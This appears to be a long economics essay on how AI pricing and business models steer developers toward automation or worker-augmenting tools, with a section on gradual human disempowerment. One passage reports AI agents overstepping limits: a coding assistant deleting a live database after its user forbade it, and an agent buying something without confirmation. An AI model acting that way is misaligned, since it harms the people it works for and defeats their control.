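If the developer charges per seat, Coach earns twice as much as Resolver, because the developer has one fewer seat to charge for whenever an employee leaves. If it charges per completed job, only Resolver earns anything.

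The developer can also choose how to charge. If each employee costs the shop $3,000 a month, Resolver saves $30,000 in wages, so the shop would be willing to pay more than $2,000 for it. A developer that can build Resolver therefore has a good reason to stop charging per seat. Coach may be worth as much to the shop, but its value comes from customers who return next year, and the shop can't easily tell how many of them returned because of Coach.

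A fee for results doesn't have to favour replacement. The shop could pay $1 for each extra query that staff settle on the first attempt with Coach's help. If the total settled on the first attempt rose from 7,000 to 9,000, the developer would earn $2,000. But the two companies would have to agree on how many of those queries staff would have settled on the first attempt without Coach, whereas they can simply count the ones Resolver handles alone.

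This difficulty may explain why Gupta found fees for results only in customer service. Fin, Intercom's support chatbot, costs $0.99 for each query it resolves. Established software companies more often keep charging per user and add a charge for usage. GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, is priced this way, so its seller still loses revenue when a customer employs fewer programmers.

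### Advertising or subscription

Advertising lets people use a service without paying, but it makes the advertiser the customer. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a platform that offers entertainment and can either charge a subscription or show ads for a product. The ads are partly informative because they appeal more often to people the product suits, but they also appeal to some people it doesn't suit. Sophisticated users know how often that happens, while naive users underestimate it.

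In the paper's numerical example, the product suits 50 people out of 100. The ad appeals to 35 of those 50 and to 15 of the others. A sophisticated person who likes the ad therefore puts the chance that the product suits them at 70 per cent (35 in 50), while one who dislikes it puts the chance at 30 per cent (15 in 50). The average is still 50 per cent, so the ad helps these people choose but doesn't raise total sales.

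The naive people in the illustration believe that the ad never appeals to the wrong person. If they like the ad, they are certain that the product suits them. If they dislike it, they put the chance that the product suits them at 15 in 65, or 23 per cent. Their average belief rises to about 62 per cent, and they buy more than they would if they understood the ad. All of the advertiser's extra profit comes from these people, and the platform takes that profit by charging for the ads.

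The platform therefore shows as many ads as naive users will tolerate, and they tolerate many because they overrate what they are learning. The extra demand also leads the advertiser to raise its price, which sophisticated people have to pay too. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. With a subscription, the platform sets the fee at everything its entertainment is worth to users, which leaves them exactly as well off as they would be without the platform.

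Offering a paid plan without ads can make matters worse. A platform with only one plan loses its sophisticated users if it fills the service with ads, so it sometimes charges a subscription instead. If it can sell those users a separate plan, it can keep them while showing ads to everyone else. Competition between platforms helps only partly, because naive users still overvalue the ads.

These results depend on naive users being too optimistic. If ads made them too pessimistic, nobody would pay to show the ads. The exact result that sophisticated users buy no more in total also depends on the assumed shape of demand. The economists say the model is a poor fit for pure search services, where people want an answer and have no choice of plan. Chatbots fall somewhere in between, because people use them to get answers but can often choose between a free and a paid version.

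Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, reach a more favourable view of advertising. They recruited 1,810 US Facebook users to install a browser extension that hid most ads for some of them. Seeing 82 per cent fewer ads increased the time these users spent on Facebook by only 6 per cent, which suggests that the ads hadn't bothered them much. In simulations based on the experiment, advertising was about as profitable for Facebook as charging a subscription and left users better off, because they minded fees much more than ads.

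That comparison holds the quality of the content constant and treats the harm from ads as the attention they take up. It leaves out the main harm in the theory, which is what people lose by buying things that don't suit them. The theory also predicts that naive users will tolerate ads, so their tolerance doesn't show that the ads are harmless to them.

The same choice arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or negotiating for a person. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?* that sellers may fund agents with ads, bundle them with other products or charge for them. They also distinguish agents that users bring from those that a shop or platform provides. A user's own agent can compare shops and should be harder to sway with advertising. A shop's agent may work better on that shop's site, but it can steer customers towards what the shop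 wants to sell and make it harder for them to leave. Customers can do little to check this if they can't see which options the agent left out.

### Why developers may keep building automation

Acemoglu and colleagues, who defined pro-worker AI, give several reasons why developers may build too little of it. One is that developers believe their customers mainly want to cut costs. If employers do want this, for instance because automation lets them avoid paying workers rents, the failure starts with employers, and developers are only responding to their demand. If developers have misjudged their customers, a rival can make money by serving them better, so the economists expect the market to correct the mistake eventually.

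A more lasting problem is path dependence, where past choices make similar ones more likely. A company whose engineers, sales staff and contracts are set up for automation can develop and sell another automation product more easily than a different kind of product. A pro-worker product might also take customers from the company's existing automation product. If the furniture shop already pays a developer $5,000 a month for Resolver, the developer would lose $1,000 a month in revenue by persuading the shop to switch to Coach for $4,000.

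A start-up has no such revenue to protect, so it should be willing to sell Coach. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that start-ups have a reason to build what large companies want, because they often build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell them their technology or be bought by them. Pro-worker tools may also need years of investment, while automation products are ready to sell.

How much this constrains a start-up depends partly on whether it can change suppliers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a developer that sells other companies access to its AI through an API, which lets their software send requests to the AI, and also sells an application that competes with theirs. The developer may gain from hindering rival applications in ways other than charging them more for access. This incentive is strongest when a rival has built its product around one AI model, and weaker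 when the rival can easily switch to another.

*The Headless Firm* predicts that AI agents will make switching almost instant, which would give start-ups more freedom than Acemoglu and colleagues fear. In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), switching is costly, so customers can do less about the faults they find and the seller has less reason to fix them. An employer that has reorganised its support desk around one AI system is probably closer to this second case.

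Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the ambition to build AI that exceeds all human abilities. They argue that this ambition influences where companies, researchers and funding agencies direct their efforts, though not what is technically possible. The ambition is hard to separate from ordinary commercial motives, since a developer may pursue such an AI simply because it expects to make a fortune.

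The economists cite data for the claim that employers automate high-rent work, but they offer reasoning rather than measurements about developers' incentives. They call their view that firms are passing over pro-worker tools an "informal assessment", and they only "suspect" that the pursuit of human-level AI shapes what gets built. They are comfortable saying that much of the investment in workplace AI is not pro-worker, but acknowledge that such comparisons are difficult to make from data.

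### When one seller controls the AI

*The AI Layoff Trap* finds that competition among the employers that buy AI worsens over-automation. When the companies that sell AI compete, its price falls. In the paper's model, cheaper AI leads employers to automate more, but until they run out of tasks to automate, it doesn't widen the gap between how much they automate and how much would be best for them jointly.

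Cheaper AI may still help the workers it displaces. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector can use the AI to replace less skilled workers, who then compete for jobs elsewhere, which lowers their pay.

Suppose a service takes $10 of a specialist's time and an hour of a clerk's time at $20, so it costs $30 to provide. AI can replace the clerk. Once most firms have adopted it, the clerks crowd into other jobs and their wage falls to $16 an hour. A monopolist selling the AI can then charge up to $16 per service before firms go back to employing clerks. At that price, the service costs $26. If the AI costs $2 to run, competition between sellers would bring its price down to about $2 and the cost of the service to about $12.

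The clerks' pay has fallen by 20 per cent in both cases. Suppose half of their spending goes on services like this one, whose prices fall in line with costs. If sellers compete, the clerks' cost of living falls by 30 per cent, and their pay buys about 14 per cent more than before. If there is a monopolist, their cost of living falls by only 7 per cent, and their pay buys about 14 per cent less.

Athey and Scott Morton call the second outcome a "double harm". Workers lose pay when AI displaces them, and market power then keeps them from benefiting much from lower prices. Economists usually expect a higher price for a labour-saving technology to help the workers it competes with, because firms buy less of it. But in this model a firm either adopts the AI or doesn't, so raising the charge from $2 to $15 makes the service more expensive without restoring any clerks' jobs.

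The monopolist can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access. If each firm has fixed costs of $50,000 and the fee adds another $50,000, the same customer spending can support only half as many firms, so customers have fewer varieties to choose from. Limiting only one of the two charges may not help, because the seller can raise the other.

The model assumes that the AI is imported, so every fee leaves the country. Athey and Scott Morton argue that this can also approximate a country whose own AI companies don't spread their profits widely. But the model fits a country without an AI industry better than the United States, where some of the fees return as wages, dividends and taxes. The double harm isn't inevitable, because displaced workers can gain from a higher charge if their new employers need skilled and less skilled staff in nearly fixed proportions. They can also lose when AI is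 cheap.

### How a socially minded seller would set its price

Leading AI developers say that they want to benefit society as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out what a company with both aims should charge if it has a monopoly over an AI that can do people's jobs. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, one of those developers. The pricing rule is:

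(P − C)/P = M/ε

P is the price, C is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. M reflects the company's aims and equals 1 if it cares only about profit. If C is $10 and ε is 3, a company that cares only about profit charges $15, because the $5 margin is a third of the price. A company that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for the economy has an M of 0.5 and charges $12.

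Lehr and Restrepo consider two social goals that require different prices for AI. The first is to widen access, which requires a low price so that more people and firms use AI and total output rises. The second is to protect workers from a sudden loss of pay, which requires a higher price so that employers use less AI while workers find other jobs. This second goal matters most at the start and becomes less important as workers leave the affected occupation, at an assumed rate of 4 per cent a year.

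The two economists applied the rule to 525 US occupations. For each, they imagined an AI that does the work at half the cost of a person. The table converts their results into prices for an AI that costs $10 to supply. The planner in the last row has the same social goals as the company above it but doesn't favour profit over other people's income.

| Who sets the price, and why | At launch, replacing low-paid work | At launch, replacing high-paid work | In the long run |
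|---|---|---|---|
| A company that wants only profit | $13.20 | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| A company that wants profit and wide access | $11.50 | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| A company that also wants to help poorer households and keep wages stable | $13.30 | $11.50 | $12.00 |
| A planner with those social goals | $10.70 | Under $10.10 | $10.00 |

For AI that replaces low-paid work, the two goals almost cancel out at first, so the socially minded company charges about as much as the one seeking only profit. Concern for poorer households has surprisingly little effect because many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect, and low-paid workers do not necessarily live in poor households. Cashiers, for example, are among the lowest-paid workers, but on average they live in households near the middle of the income distribution.

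Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI company with a lot of market power should mostly refrain from using that power, except perhaps in the first years. A monopolist's high price already slows the replacement of workers, at consumers' expense, so Lehr and Restrepo doubt that a tax on AI would help. But if competition among sellers has already brought prices close to cost, there is little to gain from widening access further, and protecting workers becomes the main reason to charge more.

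The sizes of these effects depend on the weight the company gives each goal, and Lehr and Restrepo chose those weights themselves. Their model also leaves out rents, which Restrepo and Acemoglu treat elsewhere as a major source of losses from automation. Selling AI at cost can encourage replacements that lower total output, as in the waiter example, so the case for low prices is weaker where AI mainly replaces workers in jobs with high rents.

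Both pairs of economists expect consumers to gain from cheaper AI, but they disagree about whether a higher price would help workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a higher price leads employers to use less AI, which supports wages. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, it usually just makes goods more expensive, because employers have already cut the jobs. The effect on workers therefore depends largely on whether employers adopt AI gradually. If AI becomes expensive, a support desk that still has ten people can send them more queries, but a company that has closed its support desk would have to rebuild it.

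## Arguments about what happens when human labour is no longer needed

In most of the models so far, a displaced waiter or clerk eventually finds another job, even if it pays less. If AI could do most work more cheaply than people, there might be few such jobs, and employers would have little reason to buy tools that make people more capable. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how close this is, and about whether people would keep any power over companies and governments that no longer depended on their work.

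### Useful without being reliable

Acemoglu and colleagues expect that in most cases AI will be better at collaborating with people than at replacing them, because it makes mistakes. They argue that a tool that automates a task has to perform it almost flawlessly almost all the time. Nobody would put up with a spreadsheet that made up figures, or with the AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A tool that collaborates with people can be much less reliable. For example, a stethoscope helps doctors diagnose patients even though it can't make a diagnosis itself.

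"Almost flawlessly" is too strict, because an employer gains from replacing a worker whenever it saves more than the extra mistakes cost it. Suppose a clerk handles an insurance claim for $20 and gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, while an AI does it for $2 and gets 10 per cent wrong. The AI saves $18 a claim and makes eight more mistakes per hundred claims, so the employer saves money if each mistake costs it less than 18/0.08 = $225. If a mistake costs $400 but customers bear half of that, the extra mistakes cost the employer only $16 a claim, so it still replaces the clerk, although they cost $32 a claim in total. Collaboration doesn't necessarily keep many people in work either. If a clerk can check the AI's decision in a third of the time it takes to make one, the insurer needs a third as many clerks, unless it gets more claims.

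Whether the employer can tell in advance where the AI will fail also matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this partly by running the same task many times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Two agents that both succeed 90 per cent of the time can therefore score differently. One that always fails at the same tenth of tasks scores 1, while one that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at every task scores 0.8² = 0.64. An employer can give the first agent the nine tasks in ten that it always completes and keep people for the rest, but somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

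Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy improved much more. They also describe failures outside the laboratory. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had forbidden it to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, a difference that an average success rate does not show.

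The best models of late 2026 are newer than those 15, but they still fall short on ordinary office work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both, along with four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A report that is two-thirds right is a useful start for somebody who can finish it, but Epoch couldn't publish it as it stands. So the argument for collaboration still holds for this kind of work.

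It is weaker where a computer can check the answer, because the AI can then keep trying until it passes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on such tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. When AI agents wrote research papers, for instance, expert reviewers rejected them. (Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study, so these are not independent judgements.)

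Acemoglu and colleagues say that the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present". The qualification matters because AI's mistakes are no reason for employers to keep choosing collaboration once AI makes fewer of them than people do.

### When raising wages stops being the best policy

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz allow for that possibility. They study steering, which means using policy to change which technologies people develop, rather than redistributing income afterwards. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) identifies three things that make an innovation good for workers: it makes their labour more useful, labour earns a large share of the income from the goods involved, and the workers affected are relatively poor. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*,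 an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek adds the size of the market and how much demand grows when prices fall.

In the 2020 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that if production needs people and machines together, improving the machines does more for wages than making workers more productive. Suppose a bakery needs one baker for each oven. An oven that does the work of two needs two bakers, so bakers become scarce. If instead each baker learns to run two ovens, half the bakers have no oven to run.

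The 2020 version also explains why a government might accept a less productive technology. Let Δc be the change in a person's income from a small change in technology. A competitive market settles on the technology where these changes add up to zero, because no further change would raise total output:

Δc₁ + Δc₂ + … = 0

A government that can't move money between people chooses the technology where the weighted changes add up to zero:

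θ₁u′(c₁)Δc₁ + θ₂u′(c₂)Δc₂ + … = 0

Here u′(c) is how much an extra dollar matters to somebody with income c, and θ is the weight the government gives that person. Since a dollar matters more to a poor worker than to a rich owner, the government gives up some output to raise the worker's pay. If it could move money at no cost, it would choose the most productive technology and share out the proceeds. Real governments are somewhere in between. They lose some of the money to administration, tax avoidance and weaker incentives to work, and steering technology is worth more when these losses are larger.

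Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises up to a threshold and then falls. An invented example shows why. Suppose steering raises a worker's pay by 25 per cent but reduces total output by $3 a day. Owners pay for the raise and the lost output, so a worker on $100 a day gains $25 and the owners lose $28. The government could instead tax the owners $28 to give to the worker, but only half would arrive. In the last column, a dollar counts four times as much for somebody with half the income, and one unit is the value of a dollar to somebody on $100 a day.

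| Worker's pay with no policy | Cost to owners | Worker's income with steering | Worker's income with redistribution | Steering's lead in dollars | Steering's lead, weighted by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $28 | $125 | $114.00 | $11.00 | 7.7 |
| $40 | $13 | $50 | $46.50 | $3.50 | 15.1 |
| $24 | $9 | $30 | $28.50 | $1.50 | 17.5 |
| $16 | $7 | $20 | $19.50 | $0.50 | 12.8 |
| $12 | $6 | $15 | $15.00 | $0 | 0 |
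| $8 | $5 | $10 | $10.50 | −$0.50 | −47.6 |

As pay falls from $100 to $24, steering adds fewer dollars, but the worker needs each of them much more. Below $12, the 25 per cent that steering adds to pay is too little to justify the lost output, and redistribution does better. If a safety net delivered three-quarters of the money, steering would beat redistribution by only $4 at the top of the table and would lose its lead at $36.

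Past the threshold, Korinek and Stiglitz would direct innovation towards well-being instead of productivity at work. Someone with no wage who lives on $40 a day of public support gains nothing from a technology that raises wages by 25 per cent, but one that cuts the price of everything they buy by 20 per cent lets their $40 buy what $50 did. The 2020 version also includes the meaning, identity and company that people get from a job, which employers tend to neglect because these have no market price. The government in that model gives these benefits more weight as workers' incomes rise.

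Korinek regards steering as a way to gain time. In the INET article, he suggests building other sources of income while wages still matter, such as public stakes in AI companies or a "Seed Universal Income" that grows automatically with income from sources other than labour. He thinks it would eventually be best to phase out work gradually.

In theory, there would be enough money for this. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models one group of workers who gain from AI and another whom it replaces. Because total output rises, a tax on the first group can leave both better off, but the minimum tax rate needed to do this rises as AI improves. The government therefore has to redistribute more just as the people who need it lose the leverage that withholding work gave them. Korinek and Stiglitz conceded in 2020 that transfers on this scale might be hard to sustain politically.

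### Why the powerful invest in everyone else

In such models the government redistributes because it values workers' welfare. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that this would continue. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. A state that relies on taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts, because these make its taxpayers richer. A technology company that is short of engineers pays them well and offers perks such as laundry service. People who become educated and better off this way can then demand more.

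AI that replaces labour removes the first reason. Employers stop hiring, and the state gets more of its revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Educating a child no longer brings in extra tax. Drago and Laine concede that parents would still want human teachers, but argue that nobody would have an incentive to fund the school. People without wages also matter less as customers, and companies can trade with each other and with governments instead. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't.

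Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if taxes on AI companies and their business customers came to supply shares like those of oil in these two countries.

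*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need people to run them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. Officials use discretion when they apply harsh rules, and most taxpayers pay without being forced. Even a dictator needs enough of these people to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, the public would lose this unwritten check on power. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit lobbying for laws that let them replace more.

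Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people remain at least as rich as they are now but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. If an identifiable group controlled the AI, even the milder outcome would be domination in Pettit's sense. Kulveit and colleagues also consider the possibility that nobody controls the AI, in which case people would lose power without having a clear human master.

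The argument requires AI to replace almost everyone, including soldiers and officials. If AI did half of all work, the state would still depend on the people who did the other half. Even a state that didn't need people's work wouldn't necessarily stop spending on them. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. Drago and Laine can explain this by the fact that pensioners vote, but then their conclusion holds in a democracy only if votes also lose their influence.

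### The comparison with oil-rich states

Drago and Laine base their forecast on rentier states, which get their income mainly from a natural resource. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, not a worker's extra pay. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to make them productive or win their consent. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

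The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of Drago and Laine's examples, is a poor fit. The country has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals still in the ground don't free a government from needing taxpayers, and the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

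The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom they also quote, offer a better comparison. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt, so oil revenue alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

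Norway is the other counterexample. It had been a stable democracy with capable, fairly honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. According to *Resources and Responsiveness*, political economists widely agree that a country's institutions are crucial to whether the resource curse appears.

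A stable democracy that becomes rich from AI might therefore follow Norway. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. They expect Oman's route to stop working, because rulers can withdraw concessions made under threat, and because AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt harder. They add that oil states have a reason to diversify because their oil will run out, a reason that states rich from AI would lack.

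Their answer seems right about Oman but less convincing about Norway, whose citizens didn't need to threaten anyone. But Norway is only a partial test, because oil provides about 30 per cent of revenue and the state still depends on people to work, pay taxes and staff its police and army. There is still no example of a democracy whose economy and government hardly need its citizens' labour.

AI may also yield less rent than oil. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If many companies sell similar AI, competition keeps its price close to cost, and most of the gain goes to the businesses that use it and their customers. Some of the profit would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as land and energy. Landowners are easier to tax because they can't move their land abroad.

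### Slow organisations, votes and ownership

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. AI may find promising drugs faster, for instance, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

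This is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will disappear within a few years of AI being able to do them. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process and argue that competition will eventually drive out firms that insist on human oversight. Slow change gives people longer to respond but doesn't ensure that they will. Many of the obstacles are also people whose agreement a company needs, such as regulators, doctors and managers, which gives them some power. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that the benefits of AI arrive sooner. Speeding up drug trials would save lives, but removing an official's veto to reduce delays can also remove a safeguard.

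Other critics question whether people would lose power so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. Layoffs large enough to shrink income-tax revenue could interrupt that progress, because they would also create millions of angry voters. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that even AI with human-level general abilities does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, governments will still need officials who can object.

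Votes, legal rights and property don't depend on being useful to an employer. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a shareholder receives dividends without working for the company. At a return of 3 per cent, Norway's sovereign wealth fund could pay each citizen about $9,000 a year. That wouldn't replace a Norwegian wage, but a country that bought stakes in AI companies before they became very profitable might be able to pay more.

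Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these powers also depend on people. A court order has an effect only if somebody enforces it, and voters may struggle to judge laws that AI systems have drafted and politicians barely understand. This seems a better reason to secure such powers early than to dismiss them. People can bargain for a share of AI's profits while employers still need workers and governments still need their taxes. Once that need ends, they would only have to defend the share they already have.

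How they set up that share could matter as much as its initial size. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that some form of basic income may become necessary if AI does nearly all work, but warns that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, a payment that began at a fifth of average income would fall below a tenth within eight years, without any politician voting to cut it. Reducing a payment tied to total income, or taking away shares that people own outright, would require an open decision.

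## Historical evidence that incentives change what gets invented

Governments can steer technology, as Korinek and Stiglitz propose, only if inventors respond to what they can earn. If engineers build whatever becomes technically possible next, a tax or subsidy may change who profits from AI but not what it does. Many economists believe that inventors follow profit, and some have tested this against the history of farm machinery, industrial robots and car engines.

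A shortage of workers can make some inventions more profitable and others less. If half of all aircraft mechanics retired, airlines would pay more for the Aviation Maintenance Automator, which lets untrained people do the work. But the AMT Assistant would lose half its users, so developers would have less reason to build it. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) makes the same distinction for farm technology. A tomato harvester is worth more when workers are scarce because it lets a farmer pick the same crop with fewer people, while a new fertiliser that raises what each worker produces is worth more when workers are plentiful.

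Comparing high-wage countries with low-wage ones can't show whether expensive labour leads people to invent labour-saving machines, because good machines may be the reason wages are high. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that change the cost of labour for some producers but not others, for reasons unrelated to invention. Suppose patents on lettuce harvesting double after such an event, while patents on tobacco harvesting, which the event hardly affected, rise by a quarter. Lettuce patents are then 2/1.25 = 1.6 times what they would have been if they had grown at the same rate as tobacco patents, so the estimated effect is a 60 per cent increase. The estimate is right only if patents for the two crops would have grown at the same rate without the event.

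### Mexican farm workers and harvesting machines

From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let US employers, mostly farmers, hire Mexican workers (braceros) for a season at a time. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. The US government made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962 and ended the programme in December 1964, expecting American farm workers to get more jobs and better pay.

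Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared six states where braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm workers with states that had few or none. They calculated that losing so many workers should raise farm wages by about 12 per cent if farmers changed nothing else, or by 3 per cent if farmers could buy more equipment of the kind they already had. But wages in the six states rose no faster than elsewhere, and they found no sign that Americans had taken the braceros' jobs.

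Many farmers had bought different machines instead. A mechanical tomato harvester had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled how much each worker could harvest, but few growers used it. California's growers adopted it very quickly once the braceros left. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, where the end of the programme had almost no effect on the workforce. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers, and farmers in the states that had relied on braceros grew less of these crops.

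Cheap labour hadn't prevented automation altogether. Machines picked 8 per cent of US upland cotton in 1950 and 78 per cent in 1964, while braceros were still coming. Mechanical pickers had been technically possible since the 1920s, but they spread only after growers had suitable plants, weedkillers and gins.

Clemens and colleagues mainly studied farmers who adopted machines that already existed. San asked whether the loss of labour also led to new inventions, and counted 2,563 US patents on harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985 that mentioned at least one of 16 crops. Foreign workers had done 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2 per cent on tobacco. For each additional percentage point of foreign labour, a crop's patents rose by 3.3 per cent after the programme ended. For 16 additional points, the rise was about 70 per cent, or nearly three patents a year on top of the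 usual four. The increase began almost at once and lasted at least 15 years, which suggests that inventors had some designs nearly ready and went on to develop others.

It is hard to tell from a patent whether a machine replaces workers. A 1973 patent for a grape harvester, for example, contains none of the words "labor", "work", "job" or "replace". San therefore compared farm tasks by how much labour they needed.

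| Type of task | Average share of a crop's labour | Change in patents for each extra percentage point of foreign workers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5% | −2.0% to +0.9% |
| Cultivating | 26% | +0.9% | −0.1% to +1.8% |
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% | +2.3% to +4.0% |

This fits the theory that scarce labour mainly encourages inventions that save labour. But most braceros had worked on the harvest, so harvesting also lost the most workers. San accepts that the size of this loss, rather than the type of technology, may partly explain the pattern.

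The new machines didn't make up for the missing workers. In the states that had used braceros, farmland in the counties that had relied on them most lost value relative to farmland in other counties, and it hadn't recovered by 1982. San concludes that the policy hurt farm owners without helping American farm workers, although he didn't measure whether shoppers gained from cheaper food.

San also applies the result to AI. If AI puts people out of work and wages fall, companies have less reason to invent more labour-saving AI. That would slow automation, but only because workers had become cheaper.

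### Machine makers and their customers' wages

In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues tested the theory on manufacturing. They studied 3,236 companies that patented machinery between 1997 and 2011. These companies often sell to manufacturers in several countries, so their incentive to invent automated machinery depends on what those customers pay their workers. They estimated each company's markets from where it had patented earlier, and combined these estimates with wage data from 41 countries.

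They could then compare companies from the same country whose customers faced different wages. Suppose one Swedish toolmaker sells half its machines in a country where low-skilled wages rise by 4 per cent, and another sells none there. Low-skilled wages rise by an average of 2 per cent across the first toolmaker's markets. Hémous and colleagues estimate that each 1 per cent rise in these wages leads to 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents about two years later, so the first toolmaker would file 4 to 10 per cent more.

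A general boom in the customers' countries is an unlikely explanation, because the same companies' patents for other machinery, such as energy-saving machines, didn't respond to wages. Higher pay for high-skilled workers reduced automation patents, probably because factories need skilled people to install and run automated machines.

Wage changes caused by governments have similar effects. In 22 countries with data on minimum wages, a 1 per cent increase in the minimum wage led to about 2 per cent more automation patents, though estimates based only on foreign markets were less consistent.

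Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 made low-skilled labour cheaper by, among other things, subsidising wages for people who struggled to find work and cutting long-term unemployment benefits. Hémous and colleagues compared foreign companies by how much they relied on the German market. They left out German companies because the reforms might have affected them in other ways. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents at companies with a tenth of their market in Germany fell by about 27 per cent relative to companies with none. The gap narrowed after 2010, either because the effect was temporary or because of the recession.

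That 27 per cent fall looks too large for wages alone to explain. Low-skilled pay in Germany fell by about 12 per cent relative to high-skilled pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its business in Germany, the average fall across its markets was only about 1.2 per cent. The economists estimate that each 1 per cent fall in relative pay reduces automation patents by 2.5 per cent, so the company's patents should have fallen by about 3 per cent. They compare the 27 per cent with a predicted 31 per cent, but that prediction would apply to a company that sold only in Germany. The reforms are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

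Even a modest effect can grow, because inventors build on each other's work. Hémous and colleagues simulated a 10 per cent fall in high-skilled pay relative to low-skilled pay. Automation's share of machinery patents rose by 4.3 percentage points, but by only 2 points when they left out what inventors learn from earlier inventions. They don't treat this as a forecast, because more automation would itself change wages.

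### Scarce workers and well-paid workers

In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1, Japan 13.8 and the United States 8.4. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) attributes much of the difference to ageing. Young and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories. As a workforce ages, these workers become scarcer and more expensive, so a robot that does their work saves more money.

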